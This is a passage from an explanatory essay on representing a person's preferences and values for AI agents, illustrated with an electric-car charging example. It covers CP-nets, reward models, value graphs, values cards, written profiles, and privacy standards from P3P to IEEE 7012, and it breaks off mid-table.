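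### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records preferences that depend on circumstances without using numbers. For each attribute, Lena names the other attributes that affect her preference about it, which are its parents. She then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of its parents' values. Each entry holds "all else being equal". Her charging rule has one parent, the kind of morning ahead, and two entries (≻ means "is preferred to"):

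early start: now ≻ overnight

no early start: overnight ≻ now

These entries lead to the same decisions as the two sets of weights, and Lena only had to answer two questions.

The morning needs its own entry, but entering indifference causes a contradiction. If Lena doesn't care whether she starts early, then, all else being equal, charging now before an early start is exactly as good as charging now before a late one, and the same goes for charging overnight. But she prefers charging now for one start time and charging overnight for the other. Together, these statements rank "now, early start" above itself. Boutilier and colleagues use a case of exactly this form to warn against declaring indifference about a parent variable when other preferences depend on it. Here the agent can avoid the contradiction by ranking either start time above the other, since it doesn't choose when Lena starts.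 It can then read the actual start time from her calendar and pick the best charging time for it.

CP-nets require so little information from the person because they leave out trade-offs. Suppose Lena prefers cheap electricity to expensive electricity, and clean to dirty, regardless of its other attributes. Cheap, clean electricity ranks highest and expensive, dirty electricity ranks lowest, but the CP-net doesn't rank cheap, dirty electricity against expensive, clean electricity. Her usual weights put the cheap, dirty option ahead by 0.5 to 0.2 if each attribute is at its best or worst.

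Naming a parent can also commit a person to a priority they never intended. In one example in *CP-nets*, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. The preference for fish soup holds whatever the wine, so fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine, even though only the vegetable soup comes with its preferred wine. Many people would accept the three statements but reject this conclusion, so software that builds a CP-net should show its user a few such consequences.

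The number of questions needed depends mainly on how many parents an attribute may have. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) calculates the VC dimension of CP-nets for comparisons between options that differ in a single attribute. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every combination of answers fits some network. For n yes-or-no attributes, it is 2^n − 1 if there is no limit on parents, and at least 2^k − 1 + (n − k)2^k if no attribute has more than k. Multiplying the VC dimension by about 0.415 gives a minimum number of questions. With ten attributes, the minimum is at least 425 questions without a limit, and at least 15 with no more than two parents each. These minimums hold even if the method can also show Lena a draft of her whole profile and ask her to find a mistake. If it can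 only ask simple comparisons, it may need many more questions.

An agent can quickly find the best outcome in a CP-net by working down from the parents and setting each attribute to its preferred value, holding some attributes fixed if needed. Proving that one option beats another is harder. Boutilier and colleagues found a fast method for yes-or-no networks in which no attribute has more than one parent, but showed that for some wider classes the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the networks grow. An agent that sets a charging schedule mostly needs to find the best outcome, but one that compares two suppliers' ready-made tariffs may have to solve the harder problem. If the agent only needs to show Lena a list, it can quickly find an order that contradicts none of her statements.

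### Reward models fitted to choices

Instead of asking Lena to state weights or rules, software can watch her choose and fit a reward model, a function r that scores each option. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. If Lena's usual totals were her rewards, the gap of 0.27 would give overnight charging a probability of only 57 per cent. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the probability to 94 per cent without changing the order of the rewards. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently she chooses, as well as what she wants. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses a version for picking the best of several options, where each option's probability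 is proportional to e^r.

The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent choices as random noise around a stable set of rewards, which is often wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the reward a person would assign after considering everything relevant from the choices they make with limited attention. If Lena only ever looks at the price, the agent will estimate that carbon hardly matters to her, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident. Like the log of her old six o'clock charging, this estimate is better suited to predicting her answers than to acting on her behalf.

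Developers of language models usually fit one reward model to the choices of many people, which leads to the averaging that Gârbacea objects to. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, and the model gives the two replies nearly equal rewards. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that a separate model for each person overfits when there are only a few comparisons per user, meaning that it reproduces accidents in the answers. The paper proposes learning a common starting point from many users and adapting it to each one.

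### Learning one person's rewards from few answers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of base functions that everyone shares. This has the same form as Lena's additive utility function, but software learns the attributes from other people's choices and only has to find her weights. The resulting profile is a short list of numbers, which another agent can't interpret without the same base functions, just as it can't interpret a questionnaire score without knowing the questionnaire.

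Their system uses the earlier answers to predict how the user would compare each pair of replies, then asks about the pair whose prediction is most uncertain. Suppose Lena's agent knows how she weighs cost against carbon, but her weight for readiness could be anything from 0 to 1. A pair for which her preference flips at 0.5 halves that range, and five questions that each halve the range narrow it to about 0.03, provided she makes no mistakes. If tonight's charging is the only decision, one question that shows whether her weight is above or below 0.52 is enough. If no pair differs in carbon, her answers give no direct information about carbon's weight.

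In tests with simulated answers, 15 adaptive questions did as well as over 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues then gave 28 volunteers 30 pairs of replies each, using the first 15 choices to learn their weights and the other 15 to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's standard one 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). This is the most persuasive result here because the judges were the people being modelled, though the sample was small and the base functions came from simulated users.

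The same paper compared choices with self-description. It used PRISM, a collection of preferences from chatbot users around the world, who had each written instructions for how a model should treat them. Replies based on these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for replies based on five comparisons and 80.2 per cent for those based on ten. I would not conclude from this that people describe themselves badly, because language models supplied much of the preference data and judged the replies.

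Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a person's choices to estimate how plausible each possible set of weights is. They use the average of these sets to blend specialised models, each trained on one quality such as coherence. They tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and stories. When the method had ten comparisons to learn from, simulated users preferred the personalised blend to an equally weighted one in all three tasks. When it had 100, they preferred the personalised blend 91.7, 77.1 and 64.3 per cent of the time, respectively, excluding ties.

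But the software can produce better output after ten answers without having learned what the person values. It had to estimate between 16 and 29 weights, and in a separate simulation the ranges of plausible weights were about as wide after 10 or 25 comparisons as with no answers. Those weights may be good enough to improve a summary, but a profile shouldn't present them as facts about the person. Shen and colleagues also discarded ties and answers that changed when the two options swapped places, so the count of ten leaves out questions that a real user would have spent time on. The only check with a person used a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

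Simulated users often preferred the output of a simpler fit that ignored prior assumptions. On the summaries, Shen and colleagues' method won only 28.4 per cent of decided comparisons against the simpler fit after 100 choices. However, the simpler fit's weights varied more from one sample of choices to another. A developer who only wants good output now might choose it, but steadier weights are safer in a profile that other programs will read.

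People also have to be willing to answer. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that many users gave up on earlier chat and long-survey designs, so the researchers switched to about ten pairs of statements. Each choice shifts the profile along one dimension. A small pilot suggested that most people finish. In one pair, users choose between enjoying sarcasm in almost any context and preferring sincere, empathetic language even in criticism. Someone could reasonably want both or neither, but the format forces a choice, so the profile records a trade-off the person may not make.

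Serramia and colleagues worry that people answer direct questions automatically. Someone who wants to use an add-on for a smart speaker may agree to share data simply to get past the question. The researchers propose instead to find users with similar known preferences and average their answers. Lena then has no questions to answer, but her entry is inferred. One of their measures of similarity is also unreliable, because it adds up the differences between two users over the questions both have answered. Two users who have answered only one question in common, and agree on it, therefore count as being as close as two who agree on fifty.

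### Indifference, no answer and no ranking

A blank or a tie in Lena's profile can mean three different things, and an agent should treat them differently.

| State | Formal meaning | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A | Take either, or let a minor advantage decide |
| No answer | The profile holds no comparison, though Lena may have one | Ask her, or predict the answer and mark it as inferred |
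| No ranking | Neither is at least as good as the other | Drop any option that is clearly worse than another, then let her choose or follow a rule she set for such cases |

Slightly improving one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or hasn't ranked them. If Lena is indifferent between a greener tariff and a cheaper one, taking a pound off either should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. She may rank them after more thought, though some philosophers argue that certain goods cannot be ranked.

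An agent that mistakes a missing ranking for indifference can cost its user money. Suppose she can't rank a green tariff at £70 a month against a cheaper, dirtier one, and a £2 change in the green tariff's price wouldn't help her decide. An agent that treats the two as equal moves her to the cheaper tariff in March. In June it moves her back to the green tariff, which now costs new customers £72. Neither switch went against her preferences, but she now pays more for her original tariff. If she had been indifferent in March, she would have preferred the cheaper tariff to the green one at £72, and a competent agent would not have switched her back. An agent can avoid this loss by remembering which options it gave up and refusing any that are clearly worse than one of them.

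Most of these forms cannot record all three states. An additive function ranks or ties every pair of options, so it cannot record a missing ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 50 per cent chance of choosing either option could mean that Lena is indifferent or that she can't decide and picks at random. Serramia and colleagues use 0 for a neutral preference and a separate symbol for an unknown one, which covers the first two states but not the third. When a CP-net leaves two options unranked, the reason is ambiguous. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the person has a complete ranking and that the network holds only part of it, but the same network could describe someone who has no further ranking.

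An agent can represent a missing ranking with a range of weights instead of a single set. If Lena will only say that readiness deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the range includes the tipping point of 0.52, so neither way of charging is better across the whole range. If she says between 0.1 and 0.4, overnight charging is better throughout, and the agent can go ahead without asking more. The profile should also record why the range is wide. Another question may narrow it if the agent has asked too little, but probably won't if Lena has no more precise view.

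## Representing values as taxonomies, cards and written summaries

Weights, constraints and conditional rankings can record that Lena wants the battery at 60 per cent by seven, but not why. An agent needs the reason when circumstances change. If she buys a car that goes twice as far on a charge, 60 per cent may be far more than she needs. The agent can suggest a lower figure only if it knows she chose 60 per cent so she could reach her family.

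Researchers have tried recording such reasons as graphs that connect a broad value to conditions that software can check, as cards that list what a person pays attention to when acting on a value, and as short written descriptions.

### From a broad value to a checkable property

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a graph with two kinds of node. Label nodes name ideas, such as fairness or reciprocity, and property nodes contain conditions that a program can test. Arrows run from general ideas to more specific ones, and a property node can only come at the end of a path. A node may have several parents. Equal treatment, for example, belongs under both social justice and equality.

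The main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Single parents in Barcelona took fairness to mean that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. That rule didn't suit a community supporting older people, who would mostly ask for help and not volunteer. In that community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both groups cared about fairness, so a single fairness score would have hidden the difference.

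Each node can also have an importance score, for example from −1 (the person opposes it) to 1 (it matters most). A parent's score must be an average of its children's scores. People rarely want to score every node, so *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) provides an algorithm that fills in missing scores where it can. It stops with an error message if a parent's score contradicts those of its children. People can also rank values and let software turn the ranking into numbers, but the software then has to choose how far apart the numbers are. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital, for instance, ranked justice first, then avoiding harm, autonomy and doing good.

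The same graph can serve several contexts, each with its own importance scores. A node that doesn't matter in a context scores zero there. Software can recognise a context by checking a list of conditions, such as whether a date in Lena's calendar falls within the next week.

### Scoring a charging plan against Lena's security

Suppose that, for Lena's car, security means having it ready for her family and not getting an unexpectedly high bill. Her graph has "security" at the top, those two meanings below it, and three properties at the bottom. Her sister is expecting a baby, so the graph has one set of importance scores for ordinary nights and another for the week the baby is due.

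| Part of security | Property the agent checks | Ordinary night | Week the baby is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ready for family | At least 60% charge at seven in the morning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car ready for family | At least 30% charge throughout the night | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| No surprises on the bill | Charging costs no more than £3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Osman and d'Inverno score behaviour by how far it satisfies each property, from 0 to 1:

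alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) / number of properties

Lena gets home at six in the evening with her car's battery at 15 per cent. If the agent waits until midnight to charge it, the battery will reach 60 per cent by seven in the morning, but it will be above 30 per cent for only 0.4 of the night. The cost will stay under £3. The satisfaction scores for these three outcomes are therefore 1, 0.4 and 1. If the agent charges the car now, the scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, because evening electricity is expensive.

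On an ordinary night, waiting scores (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1) / 3 = 0.54, while charging now scores 0.43. In the week the baby is due, waiting scores 0.50 and charging now scores 0.61, so the agent should start charging immediately.

This uses nearly the same arithmetic as the additive utility function, so the agent again has to apply Lena's 60 per cent rule as a hard constraint before it scores any plans.

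The formula also divides by the number of properties instead of the total importance. This doesn't affect how two plans rank on the same night, but it makes scores from different contexts hard to compare. A perfect plan would score 0.6 on an ordinary night and 0.7 in the week the baby is due.

Averaging also distorts scores higher up the graph. On an ordinary night, both parts of security have an importance of 0.6, so security does too. In the week the baby is due, having the car ready rises to 0.95 and the bill falls to 0.2, so security falls to 0.575, even though Lena is more anxious about her family than ever. This doesn't affect the choice between charging plans, because the formula only uses the properties. But it would mislead an agent that used the top score to weigh security against care for nature.

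Osman and d'Inverno concede that software could judge behaviour from the properties alone, but they keep the labels on the upper nodes so that people can see what a value means in practice and argue about it. Lena's labels connect the 30 per cent rule to her family, so she can easily see that it should lapse once the baby has arrived.

The properties are the hard part to write. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the labels and engineers to turn these into formulas. One of their own formulas shows how this can go wrong. In words, a uHelp member's requests for help should be in proportion to their offers. But the formula in both papers counts this property as satisfied when requests outnumber offers, and the worked example rates a member as fairer the more their requests exceed their offers. A programmer could spot and correct this in minutes, but a parent who had agreed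 to the wording might never look at the formula.

### A shared vocabulary for values

Lena's agent may also need to know whether "security" means the same thing in her file as in somebody else's. ValueNet addresses this problem with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that programs can reason over. De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022) wrote one module for Schwartz's values and another for moral foundations. They also aligned ValueNet with DOLCE, a general ontology of basic categories, so that software built on DOLCE can connect to it.

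De Giorgis's *Moral and Cultural Values* models each value as a frame, a typical situation with roles to fill. A frame for security might have roles for something precious, a threat to it and somebody who protects it. The published file for moral foundations, by De Giorgis and Damiano, pairs each value with its violation, so software can represent events that go against a value as well as events that serve it.

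ValueNet formalises theories of value, while Osman and d'Inverno's graphs describe what a value means to a particular person or group. Osman and d'Inverno chose not to start from a fixed list such as Schwartz's, because new values can emerge from discussions with users. The two approaches could still be combined, with Lena's graph using ValueNet's identifier for security at the top and her own properties at the bottom. Two programs would then use the label for the same concept, but the shared identifier would not settle what security requires on a particular evening.

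### Six weights instead of a graph

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires less from people than a graph does. They rate six values from 0 to 1 (curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness), but they don't have to write properties for them, because a trained model scores how well each available action serves each value, from −1 to 1. The model was trained on nearly 10,000 mostly domestic scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and scored and a team of four reviewed.

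The system then combines these scores with the person's ratings in three steps:

1. It exaggerates the ratings, so that 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12.
2. It adjusts each action's score on a value. Seventy per cent of the new score is the original score, and 30 per cent depends on how closely the strength of that score matches the person's rating. The system then scales the result by how relevant the value is to the scenario.
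3. It compares every pair of actions on each value, weights the comparisons by the ratings, and ranks actions by their average advantage over the others.

The second step ignores whether an action helps or harms the value, so for somebody who rates safety highly, a very dangerous action gets the same bonus for matching as a very safe one. The bonus is never large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions on that value, but it is hard to see why the dangerous action should get one.

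Luo and colleagues tested ValuePilot on 40 people and 11 scenarios. In one, a storm starts while the user is cooking dinner, and the possible actions include checking the windows and making a tired husband a hot drink. Participants rated the six values and then ranked the four to six actions in each scenario. The main measure compares the top action in two rankings, then the top two, and so on, and averages the overlap. Random rankings would score about 60 per cent on this measure and get the first choice right about 21 per cent of the time.

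| Method | Similarity of rankings | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 60% | about 21% |
| ValuePilot without the person's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5 with the ratings | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot with the ratings | 73.2% | 46.1% |

The ratings clearly improved ValuePilot's rankings, which were little better than random without them. Even with the ratings, ValuePilot got the first choice wrong more than half the time.

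The test was also easier than predicting what people would ordinarily do, because participants had just rated their values and the researchers had asked them to let those ratings guide their rankings. The result therefore shows how well software can apply weights that people are trying to follow.

The lead over GPT-5 is less certain than the gain from the ratings. Luo and colleagues chose the 30 per cent share partly by checking which setting best matched human choices, and they don't report using separate participants for this. They also combined the same information in other ways, and a method based on multi-attribute utility, the approach behind Lena's weighted scores, reached only 67.1 per cent, below GPT-5. Two programs could therefore read the same six numbers and rank her options differently, so a profile that stores weights should also specify the rule for using them.

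### Values cards

Ratings like these don't show what each person means by fairness or safety, and people probably mean different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants had written for chatbots. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A model that satisfies one of these groups could annoy another.

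In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to avoid this ambiguity by recording what a person pays attention to when making a choice. They count only criteria that matter to the person for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might look for one that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation and open at the right time. Intimacy would count because it is part of what the person cares about, but being open is merely practical.

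A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of such criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that people might all call "honesty". The first is about qualifying claims to match the evidence, the second is about making sure the listener doesn't misunderstand, and the third is about saying what feels true to oneself even when it is hard. An assistant would need to behave differently to honour each one.

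A chatbot writes the card by interviewing the person. It starts from a specific request, such as a parent's question about how to handle disobedient children, and asks what would be important in answering it. If the person replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. It continues until it can fill in the card.

Lena's card might look like this:

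> **Within reach**
>
> Be able to go to my family when they need me.
>
> - Times when a relative may need help at short notice
> - Signs that somebody needs help but is reluctant to ask
> - The calm of knowing that I could leave at once

This explains Lena's concern far better than the word "security" does, and it could guide an agent in other tasks, such as planning a holiday while her sister is pregnant. But the card omits the 60 per cent battery level because the definition excludes practical details, such as a restaurant's opening hours. An agent with only the card would have to guess how much charge "within reach" requires.

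Klingefjord and colleagues designed the cards for training a model that serves many people, so they needed a way to choose between cards. They showed participants a context and two cards, and asked which value was wiser. They define one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may express what really mattered about the other, or balance the other against something else. Each judgement links one card to a wiser one for that context, and the links together form what they call a moral graph.

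They tried the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive prompts, including one that asked for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

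That is strong evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the cards would make a model behave as they want. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for future work. Fell's participants also mostly felt well represented, yet some of their agents gave very different answers from theirs. Participants in the moral graph study said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which could mean that the interview uncovered their values or helped to form them.

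A personal profile could use the same kind of link to record how Lena's own values change, though it doesn't need other people's judgements of which values are wisest. If the "within reach" card replaced an older one about never wasting money, the link would show her agent which card to follow now, and in which situations. Only Lena should be able to add these links.

### Written profiles and what they preserve

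*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a person's values in ordinary prose instead of a fixed structure. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. Another, the decoder, reads the description and predicts how the person will rate new items. Profiles of people who had judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic included phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language".

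The researchers wanted to know how much is lost when a short text replaces the ratings themselves. The decoder gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A lower loss means a better prediction. They define

usable information = average loss knowing nothing about the person − average loss knowing the profile

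and calculate the same quantity for a decoder that sees the original ratings instead. The share preserved is the first figure divided by the second. Suppose the average loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings then reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75 per cent.

On all four of the large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70 per cent of the help that the ratings gave in predicting a rater's answers. That help may be small, so the figure doesn't mean that a paragraph captures 70 per cent of someone's values or predicts 70 per cent of their answers. The datasets covered American political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. In the last of these, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so only the other three provide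 evidence about people.

The figure also depends on both the encoder and the decoder. Profiles written by two smaller encoders did not help significantly with toxicity. The researchers had trained the decoder on other people's ratings and profiles, so a general-purpose agent given the same profile in its instructions may use it less effectively.

The profiles predicted ratings better than demographic facts did, except on political opinions, where people's political affiliation was highly informative. For political opinions and toxicity, giving each person the best fitting of eight shared descriptions worked about as well as writing one for each person. Two shared descriptions preserved 51 per cent of the information for political opinions and 60 per cent for toxicity. For toxicity, those two mainly separated people who were sensitive to offensive language from people who weren't. Prose can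 make a description of a broad group seem specific to one person. But a shared description reveals less about Lena than a personal one, and it may be all an agent needs for some tasks.

Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether the decoder interprets profiles as a reader would expect. In one example, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The decoder predicted "immoral" with 94 per cent probability when the profile put the collective good first, and "moral" with 92 per cent probability when it emphasised individual liberty. When the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, and the judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would notice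 subtler effects.

A more serious risk is that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the encoder may choose one arbitrarily. If it saw only Lena's midnight charging, it could write that she cares about the climate or that she is careful with money. Both descriptions would predict tonight's choice equally well, but they would predict different choices if clean electricity cost more than dirty. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could edit their profiles, but they didn't test this.

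### Structured fields or natural language?

An engineer who writes a property settles its meaning in advance, but a language model has to interpret a sentence each time it reads it.

| | Graph or weights | Values card | Written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact thresholds and scores, if the formulas are right | Specific about what matters, but without thresholds | Varies with the wording |
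| Readability | Labels are easy to read, formulas are not | Written for the person to recognise | Easy to read, though it can sound more certain than it is |
| Correction | Change one field and recalculate | Reword a line or repeat the interview | Rewrite a sentence and see what changes |
| Dependence on a model | None for simple properties, high for ValuePilot's action scores | High for the interview and for applying the card | High for writing and for reading |

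Structured fields have predictable effects. If Lena lowers her minimum charge from 60 to 50 per cent, she knows what will change, and so does anyone who checks the agent's decisions later. If she changes "likes a well-charged car" to "likes a reasonably charged car", the effect depends on the model and could change when the model is updated. A charger can also enforce a number without a language model. Fields are easier to share selectively too, since Lena can give a tariff site her minimum charge without the paragraph about her sister.

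It is risky to collect values as text and rely on converting them to fields later, because careful readers can disagree about which values the text expresses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale assigned value codes to PRISM's written instructions and had a second person independently code a tenth of them. The two people's agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with a person on the same sample was similar, at 0.55. A field derived from text is therefore one reader's interpretation, so the profile should keep the original words beside it.

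Natural language lets people express things that no existing field covers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request. Lena can write "unless my sister rings" without waiting for an engineer to add a property for phone calls. She can also read the whole entry and object to it. Language models can use such text directly, which is one reason to store preferences in natural language, as the Human Context Protocol does.

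But prose also makes gaps easier to miss. A program that finds an empty field can stop and request the missing information, whereas a language model can usually produce a plausible answer from whatever text it has. When Fell's agents had no data on a person's driving, they answered from "core values" instead.

None of these studies compared the results of giving an agent the same people's values as a graph, a card and a written profile. ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 doesn't show which format works best either, because both systems received the same numerical ratings. The choice of format therefore has to depend on what each entry is for. Anything that must always hold should be stored in a field, with the reason for it written out as a sentence.

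Lena's entry could have a field that requires her car to be charged to 60 per cent by seven, a note in her own words that she wants to be able to reach her family, and a label connecting both to security. The profile would also need a rule for when the field and the note conflict. If she buys a car with a longer range, the agent should keep charging to 60 per cent and use her note to ask whether 60 per cent is still right.

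## Standards for user profiles, from P3P to IEEE 7012

Lena's agent can use any format that suits her and its developer. But if a tariff-comparison site or a hire car has to read part of her profile, both sides need to agree on the fields and the obligations that come with each one. Standards bodies have worked on this since the 1990s, mostly for privacy.

### P3P and its preference language

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, launched the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and published version 1.0 in 2002. P3P was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A website would publish its policy as a structured file, and each visitor's browser would compare it with the visitor's preferences.

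A P3P policy consists of statements about sets of data. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, describes the fixed lists from which a site builds each statement: 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention policies. A simplified statement from a tariff site might be:

> data: home address (optional); purpose: customization; recipient: ours; retention: stated-purpose

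Even with only one item from each list, a site could make 6,120 different statements. The lists were a compromise, since people had proposed about three dozen types of recipient, while Cranor, who helped to design P3P, later saw no use in showing the public more than three. Site owners also confused the terms, and many commercial sites claimed the "historical" purpose, which W3C had intended for records that government agencies must keep by law.

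*A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)* (Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori, 2002) defines a separate language, APPEL, for visitors' preferences. An APPEL file is an ordered list of rules, and the browser follows the first one that matches the site's policy. Lena's file might contain three rules.

| Order | What the site's policy declares | What the browser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It passes contact details to other companies | Block the page |
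| 2 | It collects only her browser type and the pages she views | Request the page as usual |
| 3 | Anything else | Ask her, and send as little information as possible |

She can easily put the rules in the wrong order. Suppose she trusts her network operator, which shares customers' addresses with a metering contractor. She has to put an exception for the operator above rule 1, or the browser will block the page before reaching the exception. Rule 2 also has to use APPEL's "exact" matching, or it could accept a site that collects her income as well as her browser type.

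Few people would write such rules themselves, so Cranor and colleagues expected users to import rule sets from others. But merging an imported set with a user's own rules raises the same problem of order, and the W3C group asked for suggestions for handling it. APPEL never got beyond a working draft.

### Why websites adopted P3P

P3P spread mainly because Microsoft built it into Internet Explorer. From 2001, the browser blocked third-party cookies by default unless they came with an acceptable "compact policy", a short P3P summary. Third-party cookies are small files that companies other than the visited site store in a browser. Advertising networks and other companies that relied on them widely adopted P3P.

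About a third of the most popular websites also adopted P3P, but it remained uncommon elsewhere. In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found it on 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21 per cent for shopping searches. Visitors put little pressure on websites to adopt it. When Cranor informally polled hundreds of people at her talks, almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of P3P.

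The compact policies were often misleading. A full policy could state that a site shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself. The compact version could not group data, so it implied that the site shared both. A browser could therefore block a company's cookies because of an honest summary, but it could not check whether a more favourable summary was true. *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (Carson, 2010) reports Cranor's finding that many sites used a common loophole to get around Internet Explorer. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) states that it provides no technical means of making sites follow their policies.

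A 2002 United States law required federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, and only P3P met the requirement. But World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* calls it highly uncertain how far even government sites implemented P3P in the long term. W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part, and retired P3P 1.1 in 2018.

### Recording more than privacy

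P3P described websites' practices and let people react to them. Other projects tried to describe the person. The General User Model Ontology (GUMO), which Dominik Heckmann and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s, gave programs a shared vocabulary for facts about users, including their emotional states and personality. In simplified form, an entry for Lena might be:

> person: Lena; dimension: conscientiousness; range: low, medium, high; value: high

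GUMO also gave each kind of entry a default privacy status and a default lifetime. Heckmann's examples are emotional states, which usually last no longer than 15 minutes, and personality traits, which don't change within months. Default lifetimes are useful in any profile because an agent could discard "Lena is in a hurry" without being told to. Other research projects borrowed parts of GUMO, but it remained a research vocabulary. An entry such as "conscientiousness: high" doesn't require a program to do anything in particular, and companies had little reason to replace their own descriptions of their customers.

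ISO/IEC 24751, an international standard from 2008 for online education, took a more practical approach. One part describes what a learner needs, and another describes learning materials in matching terms, so that software can bring the two together. A simplified entry might be:

> alternative to sound: captions

The entry records what the learner needs, not a diagnosis, so the software can look for a captioned video. The descriptions of materials had more influence than the learners' profiles, and helped shape the accessibility fields in schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to label their pages. A publisher can label a video once for everybody, but a personal profile is useful only on sites that can read it. Phones and computers still mostly store accessibility settings in their own formats.

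Solid, a project started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, concentrates on who controls the data. Each person has a "pod", an online store from which they let particular programs read or change particular files. In simplified form, one permission might be:

> program: tariff site; file: charging rules; access: read

The pod's server can enforce this permission, whereas P3P had no way to enforce a privacy policy. But a program that has permission to read a file can't necessarily interpret it, so developers still need to agree on a vocabulary for the contents. Stanford HAI's workshop report *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) attributes Solid's limited adoption to the difficulty of hosting a pod, a shortage of mature supporting software and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language.

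### How IEEE 7012 works

IEEE 7012-2025, nicknamed MyTerms, is a privacy standard that lets people offer their own terms instead of reacting to a site's policy. IEEE (2026), the engineering association that published the standard in January, describes a roster of standard agreements kept by a neutral body that isn't a business. Lena's agent points to one or more of these agreements, and the site accepts one. Both sides then sign it and keep matching records.

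IEEE 7012 excludes negotiation over the wording of terms. *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* (Cranor, 2002) recounts that P3P's designers began with offers and counter-offers, then moved to a single round in which the site made all its offers at once and the browser chose one. They eventually dropped negotiation too, so that sites could use P3P without special server software.

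IEEE 7012 allows the agents to communicate through any suitable protocol. One proposal comes from Curtis (2026), in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, an individual's draft rather than an agreed standard. In its on-demand version, the exchange would go like this:

1. Lena selects the agreements she would accept, and her agent stores their codes.
2. The site's agent publishes a list of the agreements it supports and marks any that it requires.
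3. Lena's agent checks that these agreements come from the same host as her own. If they don't, it rejects them and tells her.
4. Her agent compares the two lists and picks an agreement.
5. It signs the agreement and sends it to the site.

The agreement itself is a short JSON file. Its main fields might be:

> permitted: service-delivery; prohibited: profiling, tracking, third-party-sharing

Curtis gives an example with a series of agreements that allow progressively more use of personal data. The strictest permits only what the service needs, and the next also permits analytics, which covers studying how people use the site. His matching rules produce these results:

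| Lena would accept | The site requires | The site also supports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
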